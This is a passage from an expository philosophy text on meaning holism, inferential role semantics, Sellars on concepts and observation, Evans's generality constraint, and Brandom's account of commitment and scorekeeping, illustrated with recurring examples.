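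One can also accept that a belief's content depends on all the thinker's other beliefs but deny that it changes whenever any of them does. The result of an election depends on all the votes, but one voter who changes her vote rarely changes who wins. Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, argues that the usual objections to holism work only against the further claim that every change in belief changes every content, and that a moderate holist can reject this claim. A moderate holist still needs an account of how beliefs determine contents that explains why small changes in belief usually leave contents unchanged.

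### Which inferences fix the meaning?

The other argument for content holism begins with what we can infer from a belief. The Morning Star and the Evening Star are both the planet Venus, yet someone can believe that the Morning Star is bright tonight without believing that the Evening Star is. So a belief's content seems to involve more than the thing the belief is about. A natural suggestion is that the two beliefs differ in their inferential roles, since we infer "it rises in the morning" from only one of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* describes the general theory, on which an attitude has a certain content if it plays a certain role in the thinker's cognition.

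Not every inference seems to affect what a belief says. Nora infers from "Rex is a dog" that Rex is an animal, and also that he would enjoy the park. On the traditional view, only the first inference belongs to the meaning of "dog", because "dogs are animals" is analytic (true purely because of what its words mean). "Dogs enjoy parks" is synthetic, meaning its truth also depends on what dogs are like.

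Quine argued in 1951 that nobody had managed to explain this distinction. If "all bachelors are unmarried" is analytic because "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms, we still have to say what synonyms are. Perhaps they are expressions that we can swap without making any true sentence false. In a simple language, though, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" would pass this test if they applied to exactly the same creatures, and they aren't synonyms. The test works better if the language contains the word "necessarily", since it isn't necessary that creatures with hearts have kidneys. But the test then relies on a kind of necessity that belongs only to analytic truths, so we have explained "analytic" in terms of itself.

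Quine also considered artificial languages whose inventors list certain sentences as "semantical rules", but he thought the label explained nothing. In the 1961 version of the paper, he compared asking which truths of a language are its postulates to asking which points in Ohio are starting points, since any point can be one if someone sets out from it.

Few useful words have a definition that would satisfy Quine, so the circle alone doesn't show that there is no distinction. His point about revision is more troubling for the distinction's defenders. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined that we discovered that cats had always been robots controlled from Mars. We would probably then say that we had been wrong about cats. This suggests that "cats are animals", which looks like a truth about the meaning of "cat", was never true by meaning alone.

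Content holism now seems to follow in two steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. Some of the inferences we make with a word are part of its meaning.
2. If some of them are, then all of them are.
3. So all of them are.

Wright (2002), in *Fodor's Epistemic Intuitions of Analyticity*, points out that if the argument for holism is valid, its opponents have to deny one of the premises. Atomists deny that any inference is part of a word's meaning. Molecularists say that some inferences are, but not all, so they have to say which ones, and for that they need something like the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine attacked.

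If every inference counts toward what a word means, a change in the meaning of one word quickly spreads to others. "Squirrel" connects to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia", so a change in what someone means by "Australia" also changes what they mean by "squirrel".

### If every inference counts

Fodor and Lepore (1991), in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, call this a "well-greased" slippery slope to the conclusions that no two people ever share a belief, that nobody can translate anything, and that nobody can change their mind.

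Suppose Nora used to believe that dogs make good pets and now believes that they don't. We would ordinarily say that she rejects something she once accepted. But if all her inferences about dogs help determine what she thinks about them, her concepts DOG and PET have changed, and she never accepted what she now rejects. The same problem arises for disagreement. If her flatmate says "dogs make good pets" and Nora says "no, they don't", they mean different things by the same words, so neither has contradicted the other.

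Reasoning would become difficult too. If Nora draws a new conclusion, the belief she gains changes the contents of her premises, so the words of her argument no longer mean at the end what they meant at the beginning. Psychologists would also lose even very simple generalisations. "Thirsty people who believe that there is water in front of them will usually try to drink it" is only useful if many people can have that belief.

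Ludwig points out that all this shows only that content would be very different from what we took it to be, not that beliefs have no content. Fodor and Lepore likewise admit that a determined holist could accept all these consequences. But such a holist would be in the awkward position of being unable to disagree with them about holism, because the two sides would mean different things by the word.

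The slope may be slightly less steep than they suggest. In a footnote to *Belief ascriptions and social externalism* (2013), Loeffler observes that people can have different beliefs and still be ready to make the same general inferences. If Nora knows only Rex and her flatmate knows only Fido, they have different beliefs about particular dogs, but both may be ready to infer "animal" from "dog" whichever dog they are talking about. So learning that the neighbours' dog is called Rex needn't affect what Nora means by "dog". This doesn't help much with general opinions, because believing that dogs make good pets is more or less being ready to infer "would make a good pet" from "is a dog", and people differ about many things of that kind.

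### Eight inferences out of twelve

Most holists say that people can understand each other as long as their contents are similar, even if they aren't identical. Suppose Nora and her flatmate each accept ten inferences from "x is a dog", and eight are the same, such as that x is an animal and that x can bark. Nora also infers that x would make a good pet and is safe with children, while her flatmate infers that x smells and will ruin the sofa. Together they accept 10 + 10 − 8 = 12 distinct inferences and share eight of them, so we could say that their DOG concepts overlap by 8/12, or about 0.67.

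We can measure changes of mind in the same way. If Nora stops inferring that dogs are safe with children and starts inferring that they aren't, she keeps nine of her ten inferences. Her old and new sets contain eleven distinct inferences in total, so the overlap is 9/11, or about 0.82. Her concept has changed a little, but it is still closer to her old one than to her flatmate's. Pessin's *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (1995) grants that holism has, in principle, the problems Fodor and Lepore describe, but argues that it avoids them in practice.

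The overlap will sometimes be smaller. Someone who has never been to Omaha may share very few beliefs about it with someone who grew up there, though the two can talk about the place without difficulty.

Fodor and Lepore have a more basic objection. We counted "x is an animal" among the eight inferences that Nora and her flatmate share. But they share it only if they mean the same thing by "animal", and a holist has to deny that they do. The same goes for the other seven, so by the holist's own standard they share none of the twenty inferences.

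A holist might reply that the similarity of ANIMAL is also a matter of degree, and that a shared inference should count for less when the concepts in it are less similar. In the simplest case, let *d* be the similarity of their DOG concepts and *a* the similarity of their ANIMAL concepts. Suppose each concept's similarity is its overlap, two thirds, multiplied by the similarity of the other concept. Then *d* = ⅔*a* and *a* = ⅔*d*, so *d* = 4/9 *d*, which is only possible if *d* is zero. With more concepts, every similarity would still be zero as long as each was a discounted average of others. So at least some concepts have to match for a reason that doesn't depend on the similarity of other concepts.

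We can't match people's beliefs just by comparing their words. The Victorian and the modern man in Hewson's study said exactly the same things about "Ike", so they would get a perfect score even though they were talking about different men. A German who says "Hund" would score zero against an English speaker who says "dog", although both words mean the same thing.

It would be better to match concepts by what they refer to. Block and others divide content into a "wide" part, which depends on what a thought is about in the world, and a "narrow" part, which depends on its inferential role. Nora and her flatmate both apply "animal" to animals, so we can count their inferences to "animal" as the same in the wide sense, which restores our 0.67. Matching by reference also lets them disagree about dogs, since their sentences about dogs are true in the same circumstances.

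This seems to me the best version of the similarity reply...

 but it comes at a price. The holist now needs a theory of reference that doesn't depend on inferential roles, which is what atomists were offering in the first place. Fodor and Lepore also ask what would hold the two parts together. If they are independent, a thought could have the inferential role of our thoughts about water and refer to the number four.

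Akeel Bilgrami suggested that we look only at the beliefs that matter in a given conversation. When someone offers Nora sugar for her coffee, it matters that sugar is sweet and dissolves, and both of them believe that. Her views on the sugar trade don't matter. The suggestion works well in this case, but it works badly when people argue, because the belief that matters most is then one they don't share. Bilgrami leaves the disputed belief out of the content they share, but we often need that belief to explain why they behave differently.

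### Brown cows

Fodor and Lepore's other objection appeals to compositionality, which they regard as non-negotiable. A language is compositional if the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. Compositionality would explain how we understand sentences we have never heard, and why a language that can express the thought that John loves Mary can also express the thought that Mary loves John.

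The inferential role of a phrase doesn't seem to be determined by the roles of its words. Suppose you think brown cows are dangerous. You will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", but not from "brown" or "cow" alone. The inference comes from your opinion of brown cows, which the roles of the two words don't determine. So if meanings are compositional and inferential roles aren't, meanings can't be inferential roles.

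The philosopher Hartry Field proposed to define the role of a thought by how probable the thinker would consider it, given each of their other thoughts. Fodor and Lepore reply that these probabilities don't combine either. Suppose there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, with ten brown cows counted in both groups. If nine of the brown cows are dangerous and nothing else is, then 0.9 per cent of cows, 0.9 per cent of brown things and 90 per cent of brown cows are dangerous. If the only dangerous ones are instead nine white cows and nine brown bears, the figures for cows and brown things stay the same, but the figure for brown cows is zero. So knowing the first two figures isn't enough to work out the third.

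A defender of inferential roles could say that only analytic inferences make up meaning. "Brown cow" would then inherit the inference to "animal" from "cow" and the inference to "not green" from "brown". The inference to "dangerous" isn't analytic, so it wouldn't be part of the meaning. But this reply depends on the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, which most defenders of inferential roles had followed Quine in rejecting. Fodor and Lepore conclude that we can't accept all three of compositionality, Quine's rejection of the distinction, and the view that meaning is inferential role.

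Block replied that anyone who thinks brown cows are dangerous will also infer "if it's a cow, it's dangerous" from "it's brown". If we count this inference as part of the role of "brown", the roles combine after all, and Fodor and Lepore can't refuse to count it without assuming that holism is false. Block's reasoning is valid, but it makes the meaning of "brown" depend on people's opinions of brown cows, brown bears and brown bread, which brings back all the problems about sharing meanings.

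Others have tried to do without so much holism. McCullagh argues in *Do inferential roles compose?* that a theory like Brandom's, which starts from how substituting one word for another affects inferences, can account for Fodor and Lepore's examples. Brandom himself denied that meanings have to be strictly compositional. He thought it enough that the meanings of all the expressions at one level of complexity together determine those at the next, which would still let us learn a language from a limited stock of sentences. The *Meaning Holism* entry counters with the practical point that linguists who start from what words refer to have so far got much further in explaining how sentences work.

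### Molecularism and atomism

Molecularism suits cases like Mrs. T's. If the inference from "assassinated" to "dead" is part of the meaning and most other inferences aren't, people can share the concept of assassination even if they disagree about presidents.

It is hard to say what makes this inference special. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have become more optimistic about the analytic–synthetic distinction in recent decades, though it remains controversial. Pacherie (1994) suggests in *Holophobia* that molecularists need only ask which inferences a particular mind treats *as if* they were analytic. This is a question for psychology, and Quine's arguments don't show that it has no answer. But if a botanist treats "tomatoes are fruit" as beyond question and a cook treats "tomatoes are vegetables" that way, they still may not share the concept TOMATO,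 even though Pacherie's distinction limits how far a change of mind spreads through each person's beliefs.

Atomists avoid the problem by denying that a concept's meaning depends on the inferences a thinker draws with it. Fodor held that DOG means dog because of a lawlike connection between dogs and the occurrence of DOG in people's heads. Nora and her flatmate can then disagree about dogs as much as they like and still share the concept. Fodor accepted that a creature could in principle have just one concept.

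Fodor's account has trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose that foxes at dusk often make Nora think DOG. The account must explain why her concept doesn't mean dog-or-fox-at-dusk, which would make her right about the foxes. Fodor answered that foxes make her think DOG only because dogs do: if dogs didn't, foxes wouldn't either, but dogs still would if foxes didn't. Critics have not found this convincing, and even philosophers who share his general approach disagree about how to solve the problem. It is also hard to see what in the world could cause someone to think UNLESS. And atomists still have to explain how a person can believe something of the Morning Star without believing it of the Evening Star. They could say that the two names go with different mental symbols for the same planet, but then differences between symbols would explain part of what content was supposed to explain.

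### Brandom's reply

Brandom answered Fodor and Lepore in *The Social Anatomy of Inference* (1993) and developed the answer in later work. Whiting, in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription*, describes him as trying to explain communication without any analytic–synthetic distinction. Brandom distinguishes the inferences a speaker makes from those she ought to make. In Brandom's terms, which Loeffler adopts, the inferences Nora is ready to make with "gold" belong to her *conception* of gold, while the *concept* depends on which inferences are actually correct.

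Suppose Nora thinks that gold's atomic number is 80 and her flatmate thinks, correctly, that it's 79. Their conceptions of gold differ, but when either of them calls a ring gold, the same inferences from that claim are correct. So they share a concept, and Nora is mistaken about gold.

Fodor and Lepore (2001) argue in *Brandom's Burdens* that if you think we may infer "animal" from "dog" and I don't, then we have different norms, and that Brandom has only replaced the question "which inferences?" with "which norms?" But our disagreement doesn't show that we have different norms, since two drivers who disagree about the speed limit on a road are still subject to the same limit.

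Brandom thinks the inference from "there is lightning now" to "there will be thunder soon" helps to fix the concepts involved. Fodor and Lepore object that thunder follows lightning because of the laws of meteorology, whatever rules people have for using the words. If understanding a concept required mastering every inference that is correct because of how the world is, they write, "only God has any concepts". Brandom can reply that ordinary speakers understand TELLURIUM less well than a metallurgist does but still use the same concept. Fodor and Lepore then ask what makes it the same concept. Brandom can't appeal to analytic inferences, which are good because of what their words mean, since he is trying to explain meaning by means of inference.

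Even a correct inference can become incorrect without any change in what the words mean. Whether we can infer that something is worth less per ounce than platinum because it is gold depends on the market, but we don't have to learn a new meaning of "gold" when its price goes up.

Brandom also questions the assumption that people must share an understanding of what they say in order to communicate. He thinks each speaker need only keep track of how the other understands it. Suppose Nora's flatmate counts oat drink as milk and Nora doesn't. When he tells her there is milk in the fridge, she can work out that he may be talking about the carton of oat drink. She learns what to expect without adopting his use of the word. People do this all the time, and it is a good reply to the view that every difference in understanding prevents communication. But Nora can misinterpret her flatmate, so something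 has to make one interpretation correct. In this example, it is the fact that they are both talking about the same carton, which again depends on what their words refer to.

Brandom's account also creates a problem for psychology. If Nora looks for element 80 because she wants gold, we explain her search by what she infers, not by what she ought to infer.

### Many beliefs without unstable contents

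All these objections are to content holism. They do not refute belief holism, since Nora and her flatmate can disagree about dogs while each has thousands of other beliefs.

The two claims are easy to confuse because of how philosophers have defined holism. In *Holism* (1992), Fodor and Lepore called a property holistic if nothing can have it unless many other things have it too. Ludwig objects that this definition is only about how many things have the property. A stone in an arch can't stay up without the others, but if a builder replaces one of its neighbours, the stone keeps its shape. Similarly, a belief might need many others but keep its content when some of them change.

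Davidson explained how sentences get their meanings from words by using a theory that deals with words one at a time, with clauses such as "'dog' applies to dogs". But he thought such a theory is right for a speaker because of how well it fits everything the speaker says and does. So he could accept that meanings are compositional, and that two people mean the same by "dog", and still hold that nobody could have only one belief.

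If content holism is false, belief holists can no longer argue that a believer needs many beliefs because every belief gets its content from all the rest. Under molecularism, each content requires only a few other beliefs, though each of those may require a few more. Belief holists may have to rely instead on arguments about what it takes to think of something at all.

An atomist could accept some arguments of that kind. The content of PROTON may depend only on a connection with protons, but nobody can see or touch a proton, and a person's thoughts could hardly become connected with protons in the right way without instruments, teachers and a good deal of theory. Two physicists who disagree about whether protons decay both needed many other beliefs before they could think about protons, but they are still disagreeing about the same particles.

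## What separates having a concept from merely telling things apart?

If a mind could have any concept without others, it would surely be one like RED, because we can spot a red tie just by looking, whereas thinking about protons takes a good deal of theory. Suppose someone trains a parrot to squawk "red" when, and only when, it sees something red. Nora also says "red" when she sees a red tie. The parrot may be as reliable as she is, and a light sensor wired to a loudspeaker may be more reliable than either. Yet most people would say that only Nora is reporting that the tie is red.

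Brandom chooses to begin with what separates concept users from animals and devices that merely respond to their surroundings, as Salis explains in *Concepts as inferential roles*. Brandom treats this as a decision about where to start, so it leaves open whether there are cases in between. We have to go back to Sellars for an argument that Nora has something the parrot lacks.

Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, lectures he gave in London in 1956, attacked what H. H. Price had called the "thermometer view". On this view, "red" means red because it has the grammar of a predicate and speakers tend to respond to red things with it. Sellars thought the view gets much of its appeal from sentences such as "'rot' means red" ("rot" is German for "red"), which seem to state a simple link between a word and a colour. But "'und' means and" has the same form, and there is no object or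 colour for Germans to respond to with "und". Each sentence means only that a German word does the same job as an English one, however simple or complicated that job is. So the job of "red" may be very complicated, though Sellars still had to show that it is.

### John in the tie shop

In Sellars's story, John sells ties. He learned the colour words in the usual way, except that he has only ever looked at things in standard conditions. After electric lighting is invented, he has it installed in his shop. He offers his neighbour Jim a green tie, but Jim says it isn't green and takes him outside, where John sees that it is blue. John says the tie was green in the shop and is blue now. Jim answers that ties don't change colour just because they are moved. John suggests that perhaps electricity changes their colour and daylight changes it back. Jim says that would be a strange kind of change,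 and John supposes it would. When John protests that they *saw* that it was green, Jim says they didn't, because nobody can see what isn't so.

The next time someone asks about the tie indoors, John stops himself from saying "it's green" and says "it's blue". He has worked out the colour from what he knows about the tie, so he isn't reporting what he sees. Later he learns to say that it looks green, but that the customer should take it outside and see.

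Sellars argued that John must understand "is green" before he can report that a tie looks green. When John says he sees that the tie is green, he attributes to his experience the claim that the tie is green, and he endorses that claim. When he says that the tie looks green, he mentions the same claim without endorsing it, and when he says that it *merely* looks green, he rejects it. On this account, "looks green" doesn't report a simpler and safer fact that John could have noticed without knowing anything about lamps.

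Sellars's account also explains how a tie can look red without looking scarlet, crimson or any other particular shade. The tie must have some particular shade, but a claim about it can be less specific. Similarly, someone can believe that Cleopatra's Needle is tall without believing it is any particular height.

So GREEN comes before LOOKS GREEN. Sellars then argued, roughly, that GREEN can't come by itself either:

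1. Having the concept GREEN involves being able to tell by looking whether something is green.
2. It isn't enough to say "green" at the right moments in conditions that happen to be suitable. One must know that they are suitable.
3. Nobody can know this without other concepts, such as those of daylight, lamps and the other colours.
4. So nobody can have GREEN without "a whole battery of concepts".

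John's case is a problem for the second premise. Before the electric light arrived, he had never seen anything look a colour that it wasn't, and he had presumably never wondered which conditions were suitable for judging ties. The second premise therefore implies that he had no concept of green. But without that concept, it is hard to see how he could have made a mistake when he offered Jim a green tie.

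John did have other relevant concepts. He was bewildered because he assumed that a tie can't be green and blue all over at once and could see that carrying it outside shouldn't change its colour. A parrot trained on both colours would squawk "green" in the shop and "blue" in the street without being bewildered. So the story is good evidence that having the concept GREEN requires some other concepts, especially those of other colours, and weaker evidence that it requires knowledge about lighting.

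Sellars concluded that, in an important sense, people have no concepts of the observable properties of objects unless they have all of them. Taken literally, this can't be right. A woman deaf from birth can have the concept GREEN, but she can't tell by listening whether a note is high or low, so by the first premise she lacks a concept of an observable property. A molecularist, who thinks GREEN requires only a limited group of other concepts, can accept nearly everything convincing in the story.

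### The space of reasons

Sellars had another argument, about knowledge. If John says "this is green" and thereby expresses knowledge, his report must have some authority, meaning that we can infer from it that something in front of him is green. The parrot's squawk and the light sensor's sound also have this kind of authority. But Sellars thought that John must also recognise this authority in his own report. He must know that when he says "this is green" in daylight, there is usually something green there. If a customer asks how he knows, he can say that the light is good and that he can tell green when he sees it.

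Sellars therefore held that when we say someone knows something, we are placing his state in "the logical space of reasons", not simply describing what goes on in him. We are treating him as able to justify what he says. The parrot's squawk may give us a reason to believe that something nearby is red, but the parrot can't offer it as a reason for anything.

Even if Sellars is right about knowledge, a believer may not have to meet the same standard, since people often believe things they don't know. His standard also looks too strict for knowledge. A three-year-old who says her ball is red has probably never wondered whether she is a good judge of colours, but most of us would still say she knows its colour.

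A more modest requirement, the ability to treat some claims as reasons for or against others, would still exclude the parrot. Nora can conclude from the tie being red that it isn't green and that it will clash with her flatmate's orange shirt. She can also take back what she said if someone tells her about the lamp. Both take this ability, but neither requires her to have an opinion about her own reliability.

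### Four names and three predicates

Even if Sellars made too much of justification, the parrot has a different shortcoming. It says "red" only when it sees something red, whereas Nora can think that the tie in her drawer is red or wonder what colour the neighbour's new car is. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug-and-play devices*, notes that most work on concepts is about sorting things into categories, because psychologists have designed experiments in which people respond to a stimulus. He thinks it is just as important that people use concepts to work out what is true, or what to do, when nothing in front of them prompts the thought.

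The philosopher Gareth Evans made this flexibility more precise in 1982 with his generality constraint. It requires that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. Evans exempted combinations that don't make sense, such as the thought that Ann is an even number.

Suppose a creature can think about Ann, Ben, Carl and Dora, and can think of someone as tired, hungry or angry. By the generality constraint, it must be able to think 4 × 3 = 12 thoughts. Now compare a creature that can think only three of them:

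| | is tired | is hungry | is angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | no | no |
| Ben | no | yes | no |
| Carl | no | no | yes |
| Dora | no | no | no |

No row or column has more than one "yes". This creature thinks of Ann only as tired, and thinks of no one else as tired. We could just as well describe it as having three states without parts, one for each situation. So we have no reason to say it has ANN and TIRED as separate concepts.

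A creature that could think all twelve thoughts might still have a separate state for each, but we could find out by watching it learn and forget. Suppose it meets a new individual, Eve. If it has separate concepts, once it can think about Eve it can think of her as tired, hungry or angry. If it has only a list of states, it must acquire those three thoughts one at a time. A creature with separate concepts that lost TIRED would also lose every thought about someone's being tired, whereas a creature with a list could lose one of those thoughts and keep the rest.

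Being able to recombine names and predicates doesn't guarantee having concepts. A toy with four names on one wheel and three predicates on another can display all twelve sentences without thinking anything. To count as having concepts, a creature must also use the combinations, for example by avoiding Ann when it thinks she is angry.

The generality constraint, which philosophers often use to support holism, gives it less support than it may seem to. The constraint applies to the thoughts someone can have, not the ones they believe, so a creature could consider all twelve thoughts and believe only one. It also requires only that a thinker's concepts can combine with each other, not that the thinker has many. A creature with just the concepts ANN and TIRED could think one thought, and it would satisfy the constraint trivially because it would have no other concepts to combine.

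To rule this creature out, we need to add that ANN and TIRED can't be two concepts if neither ever occurs without the other. Fodor could reject this addition. If thoughts are sentences in the head, a sentence might have two parts even in a creature that never used either part elsewhere, just as a sign saying "wet paint" has two words even if it is the only sign in town. We might never find out that the creature's thought had two parts.

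### How much recombining is enough?

*Varieties of the generality constraint* points out that invoking Evans's constraint without specifying an interpretation causes problems. The interpretations differ enough that choosing one over another can determine whether animals count as having concepts.

*The generality of particular thought* argues against Evans's strong version of the generality constraint and for a weaker one. Both versions say that someone who can think that a is F must be able to think other things about a, and to think of other things that they are F. It is difficult to say how many other things, but one answer is "some reasonable range". A creature that could think only that Ann is tired would fail even this weaker requirement.

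Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, requires that a thinker can have many of the thoughts that recombination would produce, and can have them when the things they are about are absent. Both abilities come in degrees. Imagine a monkey that knows four members of its troop. It can think of any of them as tired or hungry, but only of the two adults as angry, so it can have ten of the twelve possible thoughts. On the strict version, it fails because it can't have the other two. On a version like Camp's, it has most of what we mean by having these concepts.

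The monkey might also manage all twelve thoughts but have each one only while looking at the animal concerned. It would then do very well at recombining but badly at thinking about what isn't there. Honeybees do fairly well at both, within narrow limits. Inside a dark hive, bees can learn the distance and direction of food from a returning forager's dance. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued that bees combine distances, directions and kinds of thing freely enough to count as having concepts. But there is little sign that a bee can use what it represents about nectar for much besides finding it.

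The weaker versions therefore allow many animals to have concepts to some degree, which fits the view in Glock's *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000) that animals can have simple thoughts. These versions don't require the animal to justify anything. Reasoning requires recombination, since anyone who infers "the tie isn't blue" from "the tie is green" has to think about the tie twice. But the monkey could have all twelve thoughts without treating any of them as a reason for another, so a follower of Sellars can grant that the monkey recombines its representations and still deny that they are concepts.

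### How does a child get the first concept?

If each colour concept needs the others, it is hard to see how a child could acquire any of them, a problem Sellars himself raised. To have the concept GREEN, she must know in what conditions to look at things. To learn about those conditions, she has to notice that certain things have certain colours, but to notice this, she must already have colour concepts.

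He answered that the child acquires habits one at a time, such as saying "red" when she sees a tomato, and the people around her approve or correct what she says. None of these habits is a concept, but once she has enough of them, connected in the right way, she has a whole group of concepts together. The habits serve the same purpose as the wooden frame that holds up the stones of an arch until the last one is in place.

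This answers the charge of circularity. As with Davidson's beliefs about oaks and trees, none of the concepts has to come first.

Sellars gave a similar answer to a problem about knowledge. If John knows that a tie is green only because he knows that his reports are reliable, and he learned this from earlier observations, then those observations seem to depend on still earlier ones. Sellars replied that John must know *now* that the earlier ties were green, but needn't have known it at the time. A man may, for example, remember a sound from his childhood and realise that it was an oboe, although he hadn't heard of oboes then. But before a two-year-old could know her first colour, she would have to reinterpret many memories of coloured things in this way and use them as evidence of her own reliability, which would be hard for a child of that age.

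One could also object that the child must notice something before she has concepts, if only that this ball resembles that tomato. Sellars warned against picturing her as one of us in a strange forest on a dark night, already dimly aware of kinds of things and needing only to pick them out and learn their names. He held that noticing a kind of thing already requires having a concept of it, so noticing can't explain how she got the concept. She has sensations from the start, but he didn't count these as awareness that anything is the case. To begin learning, she only has to come to respond in the same way to the ball and the tomato. The parrot shows that a creature can learn this much without having the concept RED.

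Atomists, who think the child can acquire GREEN without other concepts, also face a difficulty. Fodor once argued that learning a concept means forming and testing a hypothesis, and that nobody can form the hypothesis that "green" applies to green things without already having GREEN. He concluded that a great many concepts must be innate, though he later moved away from this view.

Sellars's account has the most difficulty with the period between a child's first verbal habits and her full set of concepts. A girl might start by saying "red" when she sees tomatoes and fire engines. Some months later, she won't accept that a ball is both red and blue all over. Then she asks whether her grandmother's new car is red. She learns only years later that a blue tie can look green under a lamp. If she needs to know about lighting before she has any colour concepts, then she didn't have the concept RED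 when she asked about the car, even though she understood the answer and would have been surprised to see a blue car arrive.

More plausibly, she had the concept in part and grasped it more fully as she learned what else it was connected with. Sellars's appeal to gradual learning then works well, because each concept can develop along with the others. But he would have to give up the idea that she has none of them until she has them all.

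## What is the game of giving and asking for reasons, and must every believer play it?

When Nora says a tie is red, anyone in the room can ask how she knows, object that it looked orange outdoors, or buy the tie because of what she said and complain to her later. Brandom thinks her remark, unlike a parrot's squawk, is a claim because she is answerable for it in these ways. He built a theory of meaning and belief on this idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). In a shorter account in *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning* (2016), he credits the starting point to Kant, who held that people are responsible for their judgements in a way that other creatures are not responsible for their responses.

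### Taking on a commitment

On this theory, someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment, often a larger one than she realises. If Nora judges that a coin is copper, she is committed to its conducting electricity and melting at about 1,085 °C, even if she has never thought about either. She also allows other people to hold her to the claim, and she owes them a reason if they have grounds to challenge it.

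Asking for reasons makes sense only because people can be committed to claims without being entitled to them. If Nora guesses that the coin is copper, she is committed to that claim but not entitled to it. She can earn entitlement by giving a good reason, or she can pass the question on to someone she relied on, such as the dealer who sold her the coin.

Charles Peirce had also treated asserting as a kind of commitment, but he emphasized what the speaker is liable for if the claim turns out to be false. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, compares Peirce's account with Brandom's and finds Brandom's easier to defend. He adds that neither account has to start from the idea of a correct assertion. This suits Brandom, who wants to explain correctness through the practice of giving and asking for reasons.

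It is less clear what sort of thing a commitment is. Brandom has compared commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission, but Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that the comparison can't be right. We are normally permitted to do whatever we are obliged to do, but people are often committed to claims they aren't entitled to. Laurier also doubts that commitment is a matter of what anyone ought to do. Saying that Nora is committed to the claim that the coin conducts electricity might only mean that this follows from what she said. Brandom can answer that she also ought to accept this consequence or take back what she said.

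To understand what Nora has said, her listeners must know how her claim bears on others. Brandom distinguishes three kinds of inference:

- *Commitment-preserving* inferences: anyone committed to the first claim is committed to the second. "This is pure copper, so it conducts electricity" is an example.
- *Entitlement-preserving* inferences: anyone entitled to the first claim is entitled to the second, unless something else counts against it. If the barometer is falling, we may conclude that a storm is coming, but we don't have to.
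- Inferences based on *incompatibility*: two claims are incompatible if being committed to either rules out being entitled to the other, as with "it's square" and "it's circular". One claim entails another in this sense if everything incompatible with the second is incompatible with the first. Being a fish is incompatible with being a mammal and also with being a donkey, and the same goes for everything else that rules out being a mammal. So "Pedro is a donkey" entails "Pedro is a mammal".

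These inferences are good because of what "copper" and "donkey" mean, not because of their logical form. Brandom thinks a speaker who made no distinction between good and bad inferences involving "copper" wouldn't understand the word, but he doesn't list particular inferences that everyone must accept to understand it.

He illustrates this with boxes in an attic. Suppose Nora has to clear out the attic and finds a red, yellow or green sticker on each box. She can tell the stickers apart, but she learns only that boxes with the same colour have something in common. Then the owner explains that red means "throw away", green means "keep" and yellow means "decide later". Now she knows what follows from each sticker, and the stickers describe the boxes instead of merely labelling them.

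### Ana, Ben and Carla keep score

Brandom calls keeping track of people's commitments and entitlements "scorekeeping". Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are sitting around a parcel of cloth. Ben knows nothing about the cloth. Carla helped wrap it, so she thinks it is green. She also knows the shopkeeper can't tell red from green. The table shows how Ben and Carla might keep score as the three talk.

| Move | Ben's score for Ana | Carla's score for Ana | Ben's score for Carla |
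|---|---|---|---|
| Ana says that the cloth is red | Committed to red; entitled | Committed to red; entitled | No claim yet |
| Ben asks why she thinks so | Committed to red; entitlement on hold | Committed to red; entitlement on hold | No claim yet |
| Ana answers that the shopkeeper told her | Committed to red; entitled | Committed to red; not entitled | No claim yet |
| Carla says that it is green | Committed to red; entitlement on hold | Committed to red; not entitled | Committed to green; entitlement on hold |

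Ben has only asked a question, so neither Ana nor Carla records a claim for him. Throughout, Carla scores herself as committed to the claim that the cloth is green, and as entitled to it because she saw the cloth.

At first, Carla thinks that Ana is wrong but may have a good reason for her mistake. Once Ana mentions the shopkeeper, Carla knows that Ana has no good reason. She needn't blame Ana for trusting him, but she won't accept the step from "the shopkeeper said it was red" to "it's red". Ben accepts it because he has no reason to doubt the shopkeeper's eyesight. For a moment, he could tell a fourth person that the cloth is red and refer any questions to Ana.

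Carla's claim changes this. If Ana herself had said that the cloth was red all over and green all over, she would have lost her entitlement to both claims. She hasn't, so her commitments are still consistent. But Ben can't accept both women's claims, and he waits for one of them to give him a reason to prefer hers. Ana records that Carla is committed to the claim that the cloth is green, and probably thinks Carla isn't entitled to it. If Carla explains about the wrapping and the shopkeeper's eyesight, Ben will side with her, and Ana may take back her claim.

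### Being right and being taken to be right

Nobody in this conversation keeps an official score. Each listener uses everything else they accept to work out what follows from a claim, so listeners who accept different things can end up with different scores. Brandom uses this to explain how people who can rely only on each other's opinions can distinguish what is true from what someone thinks is true.

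On her scoreboard, Carla has to separate what Ana is committed to from what Carla herself accepts. Loeffler explains that philosophers call "Ana believes that the cloth is red" a *de dicto* report, because it gives the whole content of Ana's belief. A *de re* report, such as "Ana believes of this green cloth that it's red," shows both views, because it describes the cloth in Carla's words and then gives Ana's opinion of it. Ana would never put it that way herself. Carla is comparing Ana's opinion with what she takes to be the facts, not accusing Ana of a contradiction. Ana can report Carla's beliefs in the same way.

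Brandom argues that being right still differs from agreeing with whoever is keeping score, though this account might seem to equate them. Suppose all three had believed the shopkeeper. "The cloth is red" and "we all think the cloth is red" would still be different claims, because only the second is incompatible with "Ben has his doubts". So anyone who knows which claims rule out which already treats being red as different from being thought red, even by everyone.

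In *Brandom and the brutes*, Griffin (2018) is not persuaded by Brandom's account of objectivity. The argument shows that people who play the game can make sense of everyone being wrong, but it leaves open what would make them wrong. The obvious answer here is the colour of the cloth, which doesn't depend on anyone's score.

### Following a rule

Scorekeeping is only useful if some ways of keeping score are correct and others aren't. Brandom thinks that following a rule is more than behaving regularly, so he doesn't define the correct way as the way people usually keep score.

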